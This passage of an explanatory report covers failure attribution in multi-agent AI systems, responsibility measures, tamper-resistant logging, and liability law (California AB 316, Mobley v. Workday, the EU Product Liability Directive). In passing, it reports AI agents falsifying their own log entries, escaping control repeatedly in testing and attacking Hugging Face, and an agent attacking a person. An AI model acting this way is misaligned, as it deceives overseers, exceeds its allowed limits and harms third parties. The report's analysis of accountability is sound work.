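| Who&When, short logs | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | No |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | No |
| Who&When, all | Luo and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% | Yes |
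| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues, using GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% | No |

Part of the improvement comes from better models. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 each whole log, it identified the right agent in 65.8% of cases and the right step in 28.3%. GPT-4o scored about 55% and 10% under the same conditions. Organising the log then added 18 percentage points for the step but only 4 for the agent.

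Liao and colleagues got similar results with GPT-4o itself, so method matters too. However, their method includes rules for assigning responsibility, for example between the agent that writes a plan and the agent that carries it out. If those rules match the habits of the experts who labeled Who&When, the scores may overstate the method's accuracy.

The computation needed to trace a failure is no longer much of an excuse for not doing it. On LongRCA, the method in *CoLFA* used 22,400 tokens per log and was nearly three times as accurate as reading one step at a time with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which used about 950,000.

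### What fuller logs add

Who&When records each agent's output but not its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. For instance, if an agent gives a wrong figure, a developer can't tell whether it misread a correct source or copied a wrong one.

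Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with much fuller logs. Each log contains the task, the agents' prompts and tools, the system's design, and the exact input, output and tool results at every step. With the full logs, a model identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With the outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. The paper reports the gain for the step as 76% in relative terms, or about 13 percentage points. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspect step raised accuracy on the step to 33.3%.

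Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy the most, from 30% to 19%, while removing the information about prompts and system design lowered it to 23%. Even with full logs, the model found only 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a Magentic-One run, where an error has the longest time to spread, compared with 52% of those in the last third.

### Why the scores may be misleading

Researchers can get reliable answers about which step caused a failure by creating the errors deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro benchmark contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple program on the text logs, and it found the right step in 90.9% of cases. The same method found the right step in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

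The program compares words and strings of letters without understanding the task, so it may have learned how inserted errors tend to be worded. It also had thousands of examples to learn from in Who&When Pro but only about two hundred in TraceElephant. Either way, the 90.9% figure is a poor guide to how often anyone could trace a real failure.

Natural failures have the opposite problem, because the experts' answer may not be the only reasonable one. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept its decision to write code. The paper concludes that models are better at attribution than earlier scores imply, because benchmarks with a single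 answer mark sensible alternatives as wrong. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even Who&When Pro accepts several answers in some cases.

This explains some of the low scores but probably not all of them. On LongRCA, the predictions in *CoLFA* missed the marked step by an average of 35 steps, and only 36% were within five. Some of the distant predictions may be defensible, but most probably aren't. If experts can't agree on which step was at fault, a better model won't settle a dispute between the operators of two agents.

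### One wrong dose and three agents

The definition behind these scores is precise enough to test on an example. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ[i, t] be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. For a failed run, the set of decisive errors is

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i, t]) = 0},

and the benchmark's answer is the member of this set with the smallest t.

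Suppose a research agent reads that the maximum daily dose of a medicine is 40 mg but records 400 mg. A checking agent, whose job is to compare every figure with its source, approves the notes. A writing agent then publishes a leaflet for patients. The run fails if the leaflet contains the wrong dose.

Correcting either the research agent's note or the check would have prevented the failure, so both steps belong to the set. The writing agent's step also belongs if the agent had instructions to look up every dose before publication. If its job was only to improve the wording, it made no mistake to correct.

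Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step, which here is the research agent's. This is a convention for dealing with several decisive errors, and other conventions give different answers:

| Convention | Agent named |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure | Research agent |
| Step at which failure became inevitable | Checking agent, if the writing agent had no duty to check |
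| Last visible error | Writing agent |

Chen and colleagues use the second convention. They argue that an error is recoverable as long as another agent has the job of catching it, so the failure belongs to the agent that fails to catch it. This is close to role responsibility, but it can make a careless research agent look faultless as long as a checker comes after it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against the third convention because it mistakes the place where someone noticed a problem for its cause. If a different firm runs each of the three agents, the choice of convention determines which firm has to explain itself first.

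The definition also leaves open what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps change "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this assumption makes the first mistake decisive, however trivial, because correcting it also removes every later mistake. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the corrected step, which is more realistic but makes the outcome harder to establish.

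Even an actual rerun can mislead, because models do not give the same output every time. If a team of agents would succeed in 30% of reruns from step 5 without any correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. A fair test would compare many reruns with the correction to many without it. *TrajAudit* (2026) resumes coding agents from a corrected step and treats a successful rerun as evidence of a causal link, but not as proof that the step was the only cause.

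Sometimes no single correction is enough, so the set is empty. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their cases, agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, a coordinator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution at step 12. Wang and colleagues name step 12, although they say the two earlier steps also contributed.

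### Degrees of responsibility

The set of decisive errors can also be empty when more agents erred than it took to cause the failure. Suppose three reviewing agents vote on whether to publish a report, a majority is enough, and all three approve a report that contains a false claim. Correcting any one vote still leaves a two-to-one majority for publishing, so none of the three votes is a decisive error. The reviewers still seem to have contributed to the failure, and by Braham and van Hees's test, all three are causes.

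Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a score instead:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for this action to decide the outcome. In the unanimous vote, each reviewer's vote would have been decisive if one other reviewer had voted no, so k is 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2. If the vote had been two to one, each approving vote would have been decisive without any other change, so k would be 0 and each approving reviewer would score 1. If eleven reviewers had voted unanimously, five others would have had to change their votes for any one vote to be decisive, so each reviewer would score 1/6.

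These scores don't have to add up to 1, so they don't divide responsibility into shares. The three unanimous reviewers' scores add up to 1.5, and in the wrong-dose example, the research agent and the checking agent each score 1. Each reviewer's score also falls as reviewers are added. If 101 reviewers all approve, each scores 1/51, even if they run on the same model and repeat the same mistake.

Scoring each agent separately shouldn't make its operator less responsible. If one operator runs all three reviewers from the same prompt, a better prompt might have reversed all three votes. In that case, the operator's choice of prompt would have a responsibility score of 1, although each agent scores only 1/2.

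Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what someone knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame is closer to moral responsibility, but someone still has to decide whether to use the operator's actual beliefs or those a careful operator would have had.

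### From a step to a person

The decisive error and the degree of responsibility both measure whether an action made a difference to the outcome. They don't show whether anyone had a duty to act otherwise, could have known of the danger, or could have prevented it without an unreasonable burden, so they don't determine who is morally or legally responsible.

Methods that name only an agent and a step can also miss the underlying cause. If the research agent misread the dose, the underlying fault might be a model that often misreads numbers, which is mainly the developer's concern, or an operator's decision to use a cheap model for medical work. Or the agent might have accurately copied a wrong dose that an outsider had planted on a website. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the hidden instruction was in a prompt, which is not a step, so these methods would identify a biased prediction but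 miss the person who wrote the instruction.

Sometimes the fault lies in how the whole team of agents is organised. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 200 runs and sorted the failures into 14 types, a classification they call MAST. Six of the systems they examined failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

| MAST category | Share of failures | Most common type |
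|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting inconsistently with stated reasoning (14.0%) |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%) |

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from organisation and coordination rather than the limits of individual agents. This would put more of the responsibility on whoever designed the team. But the name of one of their categories, "specification issues", may exaggerate the designer's part, because the category includes agents that disobey a clear instruction or repeat finished work. Redesigning one system, ChatDev, improved its performance by 15.6%, so better organisation helped, but many failures remained.

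The methods' accuracy also limits their use. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall, which helps a developer decide what to repair first. But a person facing a claim over one particular harm needs the right answer in that case, and methods that name the wrong agent about three times in ten can't reliably give it. Wang and colleagues say their tool is for diagnosis, not for "judgment or accountability", and should assist human analysis.

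### Records that cross company boundaries

All these methods start with a log of the whole run. If the research, checking and writing agents belong to three different firms, each firm may have only its own part, and an investigator has to connect the parts. That takes four kinds of record:

| Record | What it would establish about the wrong dose | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which running agent wrote the notes, and who operates it | Whether the operator was at fault |
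| Delegation record | Who authorised the agent to do the work, and within what limits | Whether the authorisation was sensible |
| Message provenance | That the checking agent received "400 mg" from the research agent | Whether the figure was true |
| Tamper-resistant log | That nobody changed the records afterwards | Whether the original entries were complete and honest |

An agent identifier has to point to a particular running agent and to an operator someone can contact. The model's name is not enough, since thousands of operators may use the same model. The agent's public name is not enough either, since Shambaugh could not find the person behind MJ Rathbun.

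A delegation record is a signed statement that an operator has allowed an agent to do specific things until a set date. If that agent hands part of the job to another, the second agent's record should include the first agent's record and grant no wider powers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building these records on the systems that already let people give one website limited access to their account on another.

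To record a message's provenance, the sending agent's software attaches a digital signature and a list of the earlier messages it drew on. The signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The writing firm could then prove that the checking firm had approved the notes. These records are less reliable for tracing individual claims, because an agent may reword what it read or list the wrong sources.

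A log can be made tamper-resistant by linking its entries. The software calculates a short fingerprint, h, for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a standard function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. If someone alters entry 5, the fifth fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. A firm could recalculate them all to hide the change, so it also has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outside party. The fingerprints still cannot expose an entry that was false when the software wrote it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own records, so the software around an agent should write the log and store it where the agent cannot edit it.

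### Standards and their costs

Firms can use these records together only if they agree on a format. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST was still gathering views at that stage, having asked for information on agent security and published a concept paper on how organisations might identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so the initiative does not by itself oblige operators to identify agents. Legal duties to keep logs come from other sources, such as the European Union's AI Act.

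The most serious drawback is probably the loss of privacy. An agent's input may include a customer's emails, medical details or a firm's trade secrets, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that inputs are the most useful part of a log. Recording less would protect people but make failures harder to investigate. A firm can reduce this conflict by keeping the text private and giving outsiders only the fingerprints until there is a formal inquiry. If it stores the text separately from the chain, it can also delete personal data later without breaking the remaining links. But the firm still has to keep the text for as long as anyone might need it, and the text can leak during that time.

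Agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to bring into any identifier scheme, because their operators can leave out the identifier and the developer cannot add one later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests that firms supplying computing power, tools and services could help make such agents visible. For example, a payment service might refuse an agent without an identifier. This would work less well on ordinary websites, where an agent can use a browser and pass for a human visitor.

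The firm that accepts work from an unidentified agent is easier to find than the agent. The firm can refuse the work or check it, and if it does neither, it can reasonably be held responsible for the errors it passes on.

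## California's ban on blaming the AI, and American liability law

Good records can show which agent did the damage and who operated it, but a court still has to decide whether anyone must pay. Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from defending themselves by arguing that the AI chose the harmful act by itself.

### The defence that AB 316 removes

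Section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* applies when a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law covers developers, operators and firms that adapt someone else's model, but probably not a website that only hosts an agent's account, as GitHub did for MJ Rathbun.

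Defendants can still make other arguments, including presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". In the example of the medicine leaflet with the wrong dose, the firm that ran the research agent could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that the error arose elsewhere, that no careful firm would have expected it, or that the checking firm should have caught it.

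The ban could matter a good deal when a court divides a loss according to fault. Suppose a patient loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the research firm, 20% to the checking firm and 50% to the AI. If each firm owes only its own share, the patient recovers only $50,000, because an AI has no money. Under AB 316, a defendant can probably shift fault only to people and organisations, which a court can order to pay.

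Nobody seems to have won a case with this defence before California banned it. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the final bill, calls the ban "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence. Defendants in AI cases had instead relied on free speech, the federal law Section 230, or gaps in the plaintiff's proof. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway.

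TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness. In a joint letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that defendants would lose the right to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The legislature then added a clause protecting the right to present such evidence, which answers most of the objection. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case.

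The added clause also left an ambiguity, because the final text allows evidence about foreseeability, while the official analysis describes the bill as an attempt to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. A court would normally follow the text. A defendant who may not argue that the AI acted by itself could then use much the same evidence to argue that no careful company would have expected its system to do this. So AB 316 does not settle the case that worried Matthias, in which a machine does something its makers could not have predicted.

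The law is less than a year old, and no widely reported ruling has applied it. It may rarely decide a case, because plaintiffs usually base their claims on what people did.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent does not qualify, because the law does not recognise it as a person. Companies are legal persons only because legislation makes them so, and they can own assets and buy insurance. The University of San Diego, whose Children's Advocacy Institute sponsored AB 316, pointed out in a letter (2025) that an AI has neither insurance nor a bank account. If the law let a company blame its AI, an injured person would have nobody to collect from.

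The Senate committee's analysis describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried a similar defence. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to a funeral first and claim a discount for the trip afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

Nippon, a company, sued OpenAI over the roughly $300,000 it had spent responding to court filings drafted with ChatGPT's help. According to JetStream, a security firm, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a person and that the user made the choices. AB 316 does not prevent this argument, because OpenAI is blaming the user rather than the AI.

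Treating AI as a tool can make it harder for victims to get compensation, however. Under vicarious liability, a company is generally liable if its employee carelessly deletes a customer's files at work, even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee well. If an AI agent deletes the same files, there is no employee whose carelessness makes the company liable. Unless a contract covers the loss, the customer usually has to prove that the company itself was careless or that the software was defective.

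Extending vicarious liability to AI agents would remove this difference, but it could create a new excuse. Employers are generally not liable for what employees do outside the scope of their work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) asks whether the owners of rogue AI systems would similarly argue that the AI had exceeded its duties. OpenAI's agents had instructions to solve a test, so OpenAI could have argued that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their work.

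### Carelessness before the harm

A defendant can be liable for negligence even if no one was doing anything wrong when the harm occurred. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the damage, but the breach can come months before the damage. The California Legislature's analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A self-driving car later meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can rely on the skipped tests as the breach, regardless of why the software made the car speed up.

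An operator can be careless in setting up an agent, for example by giving it permissions it doesn't need, or in leaving it running after a warning. A lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on the claim that the company failed to respond to warnings, although the direct wrongdoer in that case was a human user. The law firm Edelson's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) alleges that a man used ChatGPT to produce dozens of false psychological reports about his former girlfriend. OpenAI's safety systems had triggered a ban on his account, which the company upheld on appeal and then reversed the next day. When the woman later reported him, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, took no action she could see.

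These are one side's allegations, but they show why a plaintiff may not need AB 316, which the application does not cite. Her argument is about OpenAI's own decisions, including how it designed the model, so OpenAI could not answer it by pointing out that ChatGPT wrote the reports.

Her lawsuit also includes a product liability claim. In California, a maker can be strictly liable for a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings, so the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. A design can be defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Courts may disagree about whether an AI service is a product, particularly if a company rents it out online. Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so it is poorly suited to claims over a lost job or a damaged reputation.

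California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on consumer protection law and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public rights. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. The complaint, as quoted in Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026), alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another escape. But a public nuisance claim is mainly a way to stop the danger, so a win for the state would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

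### A software vendor as an employer's agent

The law of agency is more useful when the legal agent is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case filed in California in 2023, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software screened out his job applications because of his race, age and disability. Workday sells the software to employers and did not offer the jobs itself. Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, so Workday argued that the law did not apply to it.

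The judge agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be a legal agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Maynard Nexsen, another law firm, points out that an employer's legal agent counts as an employer under the federal statutes, so applicants can sue the vendor directly. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had also argued that these laws cover vendors of AI tools, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

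The legal agent in this ruling is Workday, not its software. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. No court has found that Workday discriminated or, after a trial, that it acted as any employer's agent.

In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), she found Mobley had met a low bar by alleging a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to sort applicants. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believes this was the first such order in an American case about AI and age. More than 15,000 people have joined.

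Workday asked the court to break up the group on 10 November 2026, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these applicants, and that each employer turns on and configures the features itself. It also says that the records contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation.

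Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is a fair reason not to attribute every rejection to the software, but it is weak evidence that the software had no effect, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. Only a comparison of rejection rates by age could show a difference, and the missing age data makes that difficult.

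Another dispute could end the age claim for everyone. Mobley relies on disparate impact, a type of claim that challenges a practice for disadvantaging one group, whether or not anybody intended it. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law allows only existing employees, not job applicants, to bring such claims. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, HR Dive reports, but a 2017 ruling from the court hearing Mobley's case allowed applicants to bring them. The charitable arm of AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, sided with the applicants (Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026)). The judge has refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026)), but an appeals court could still disagree.

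### One rejected applicant and three companies

Suppose an employer buys a screening service from a vendor, which runs it on a model rented from a developer. The vendor's agent scores each application, and the employer's own agent emails a rejection to anyone with a low score. A recruiter at the employer once added a line to the settings asking for people "early in their careers". She has since left, and nobody has looked at the settings again.

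Over the next year, 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply. The pipeline passes 300 of the younger applicants (30%) and 180 of the older ones (18%). Overall it passes 24%, so if age made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the groups would be

√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.019.

The actual gap is 0.12, or about 6.3 standard errors. American courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

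A rejected applicant aged 55 would have to prove something different against each company:

| Defendant | What she must prove | Where her proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | That a specific practice rejected older applicants more often | Missing ages; a court may not allow applicants to bring the claim; the employer may show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Vendor | The same, and that the employer had delegated the task of rejecting people | The employer set the criteria, or its staff made the real decisions |
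| Developer | Usually negligence or a product defect, because no employer delegated anything to it | The bias came from the instruction; a lost job is a purely financial loss, which these claims often don't cover |

She can strengthen her case by having an expert rerun the same applications without the recruiter's instruction. If the pipeline then passes 300 younger applicants and 280 older ones, the instruction accounts for 10 of the 12 percentage points of the original gap. The remaining 2 points are about one standard error and could easily be chance. Her claim against the developer then looks very weak, and her claim against the employer much stronger. The vendor might still be liable, because its software applied the instruction to every applicant and it could have warned customers about settings that tend to exclude older people.

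To run this test, she would need a court order for access to the software, along with the old settings and the same version of the model. If the vendor has changed models, a rerun may show little about why she was rejected. The missing ages are a less serious problem because an expert can estimate them from graduation dates, though applicants who omit those dates may differ from the rest.

The recruiter's departure does not help the employer much. Writing the settings was part of her job, so the law would generally treat her instruction as the employer's, and the employer kept using it after she left. Her departure could make it harder for the applicant to prove intentional discrimination, because the recruiter knew what the line was for and may be hard to find.

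AB 316 would stop all three companies from blaming the AI in a claim under California law, but it probably would not govern a claim under federal age law. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *AB 316* (2025) warns employers that the ban covers discrimination claims by applicants. The vendor could still blame the employer's instruction, because that instruction was a human decision. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has since barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

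### Does existing law leave a gap?

Those who think developers can escape liability point out that negligence covers only risks a reasonable person would have foreseen, and that AI systems do things nobody designed or wanted. The Assembly committee accepts in its analysis that some harms will not be traceable to any human design choice. It also asks how claims that depend on intent, such as fraud, would work when the false statement came from an AI. Delay is another concern. The Children's Advocacy Institute complained that courts took 25 years to apply ordinary product liability to Amazon's marketplace.

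The case for relying on existing law starts from an old argument by the judge Frank Easterbrook, which the same analysis cites. He thought general legal principles could handle most new problems on the internet, and that a separate "law of cyberspace" made no more sense than a "law of the horse". In current AI cases, plaintiffs have found human conduct to challenge, such as using an algorithm to fix prices or failing to take enough care when letting children use a chatbot.

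Foreseeability is also less of an obstacle to liability than it seems, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not every detail of it. The more often agents escape their limits, the harder it becomes to call an escape unforeseeable. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

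Existing law therefore seems able to handle most of the harms that better testing or supervision would have prevented. It is weaker when a company took every reasonable precaution and its AI agent still harmed a stranger. The victim may then recover nothing, although an employer would have been liable if a human employee had carelessly done the same thing. Even when the law favours the victim, a claim can fail because the victim can't afford an expert or obtain the records needed to prove it.

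Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that AB 316 came too early because lawmakers had not yet worked out how to divide responsibility among developers, application makers and users. That question is still unresolved, but the bill did not have to settle it, because none of the possible divisions would make the AI responsible for any part of the harm.

### What strict liability would change

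A numerical example helps to show what strict liability would and wouldn't do. In a 1947 case, the judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the expected harm it would prevent. If the precaution lowers the probability of a loss L from p₀ to p₁, leaving it out is negligent when

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a stranger a $1 million loss, and a monitor would cut that chance to 1%. The monitor would prevent an expected loss of $40,000 a year. An operator that goes without it is negligent if it costs $20,000 a year. If it costs $60,000 a year, the operator can reasonably go without it, and strangers bear an expected loss of $50,000 a year without compensation.

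Strict liability would make the operator pay that $50,000. The operator still would not buy the monitor, because it would spend $60,000 to save $40,000, but it might stop using the agent. If the agent earns $30,000 a year, running it is profitable under a negligence rule and loses money under strict liability. The main advantage of strict liability is therefore that operators must consider whether an agent is worth running at all, as well as whether they are running it carefully.

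The main objection to strict liability is that it could also discourage useful work. TechNet warned that unpredictable liability for every AI-driven action would reduce investment in research. An agent that fixes free software may benefit thousands of people and earn its operator nothing, so an operator liable for any harm it causes might stop running it even if the benefits far exceed the harm. Strict liability also does little for victims when the operator can't pay, unless the law requires insurance. The victim would still need to identify the operator and prove which agent caused the loss, which can be the hardest part in a long pipeline.

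The rules for animals offer a narrower model. Traditionally, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for injuries it causes, but the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew it was unusually dangerous. California is stricter about dog bites and holds owners liable even for a first bite. The University of San Diego's letter made a more modest point about dogs, that a negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog.

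A rule based on known danger would treat the two incidents of 2026 differently. OpenAI had already seen its agents break into internal systems, so it would be strictly liable for the attack on Hugging Face. Rathbun's operator might escape liability for the agent's first attack, since there is no record of an earlier one. Under the rule for wild animals, the operator would be liable even for that first attack.

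The comparison with dogs is imperfect because each dog is an individual, whereas thousands of operators may run the same model. If one copy attacks somebody, it isn't clear whether all the other operators should count as warned, especially if their agents have different instructions. A developer also shapes its model's behaviour far more closely than a breeder shapes a dog's, so a rule aimed only at keepers could leave the developer with too little liability. Strict liability is probably best suited to businesses that give agents power over other people's property or systems, because these businesses can buy insurance and can choose not to grant that power.

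### The federal bills

Congress has not passed any of these rules, but Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would be the larger change, since hacking is currently a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

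The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to strict liability. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The two other major proposals focus on regulation. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so AB 316 would probably survive.

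The draft's liability rule would fit the Hugging Face attack well, because no human intended the attack and OpenAI had developed the models. It would help less in a case like Rathbun's, where the operator had switched between models from several developers. Shambaugh would first have to find out which model wrote the article, and the operator has deleted the agent's records.

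## The European Union's product liability rules and AI Act

An American victim of an AI agent usually has to prove that somebody was careless. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, removes that burden for some kinds of harm when it takes effect in December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. California's AB 316, by contrast, only removes one defence. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on firms before any harm occurs.

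Member states have to pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that day. The published text reads "after 9 December", but a correction moved the start one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive that this one replaces, unless an update changes them so much that the law treats them as new.

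By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Reed Smith knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a country misses the deadline, a consumer there generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

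### Software that goes wrong after the sale

Under the product liability rules, software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers don't supply it commercially, so the developers of a free agent program may not be liable. But a firm that builds such a program into something it sells is liable for the program's defects.

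A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider whether the product can keep learning after the sale, and how other products that people are likely to connect to it might affect it. A firm whose agent takes work from other agents therefore can't defend the agent merely by showing that it is safe on its own.

The preamble to the Directive adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. This rejects the excuse made by the manufacturer in Matthias's similar case of a lift that changed its own settings. But a manufacturer is still not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, whatever the firm knew. AI developers may well try this defence, since nobody can fully predict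 what a model will do. It looks weak when the general tendency is well known, such as agents ignoring limits on their task, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular act. Finland excludes the defence altogether.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that is still under their control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that sells online access to a model can change it at any time, so it remains liable for defects that appear later. Developers have a better argument that their control has ended when they release a model for download, because they can't alter the copies.

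Memory files are a harder case. Suppose an agent saves a false claim months after the sale and acts on it in every later session. If the agent runs on the manufacturer's service, the manufacturer could probably have prevented or corrected the error, which looks like a software defect that arose after the sale. If the file is on the buyer's computer and the buyer can edit it, the manufacturer's responsibility is less clear.

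### Three agents and a folder of photographs

A woman in Lithuania subscribes to an assistant that keeps her laptop in order. The assistant firm sells it under its own name but builds in agents from a diagnosis firm and a file firm. The diagnosis firm's agent works out what is wrong, and the file firm's agent moves and deletes files. All three firms released their agents in January 2027.

When the laptop runs out of space, the diagnosis agent mistakes a folder of family photographs for temporary copies and gives an instruction to delete it. The assistant's own agent passes the instruction to the file agent, which permanently deletes the folder. A recovery company charges the woman €2,400 to restore the photographs. The folder also contained drawings for her freelance work, which cost her €3,000 to redo.

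She can claim the €2,400 but not the €3,000, because the Directive does not cover data that people use for professional purposes. If she had a free backup of the photographs, she would have no material loss to claim for.

| Firm | Why it may be liable | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant firm | It made the whole product and is liable for defective components it built in | The product was as safe as people can expect, for example because it asked her to confirm the deletion |
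| Diagnosis firm | Its defective component made the assistant defective | Its agent was sound, and the assistant had described the folder wrongly |
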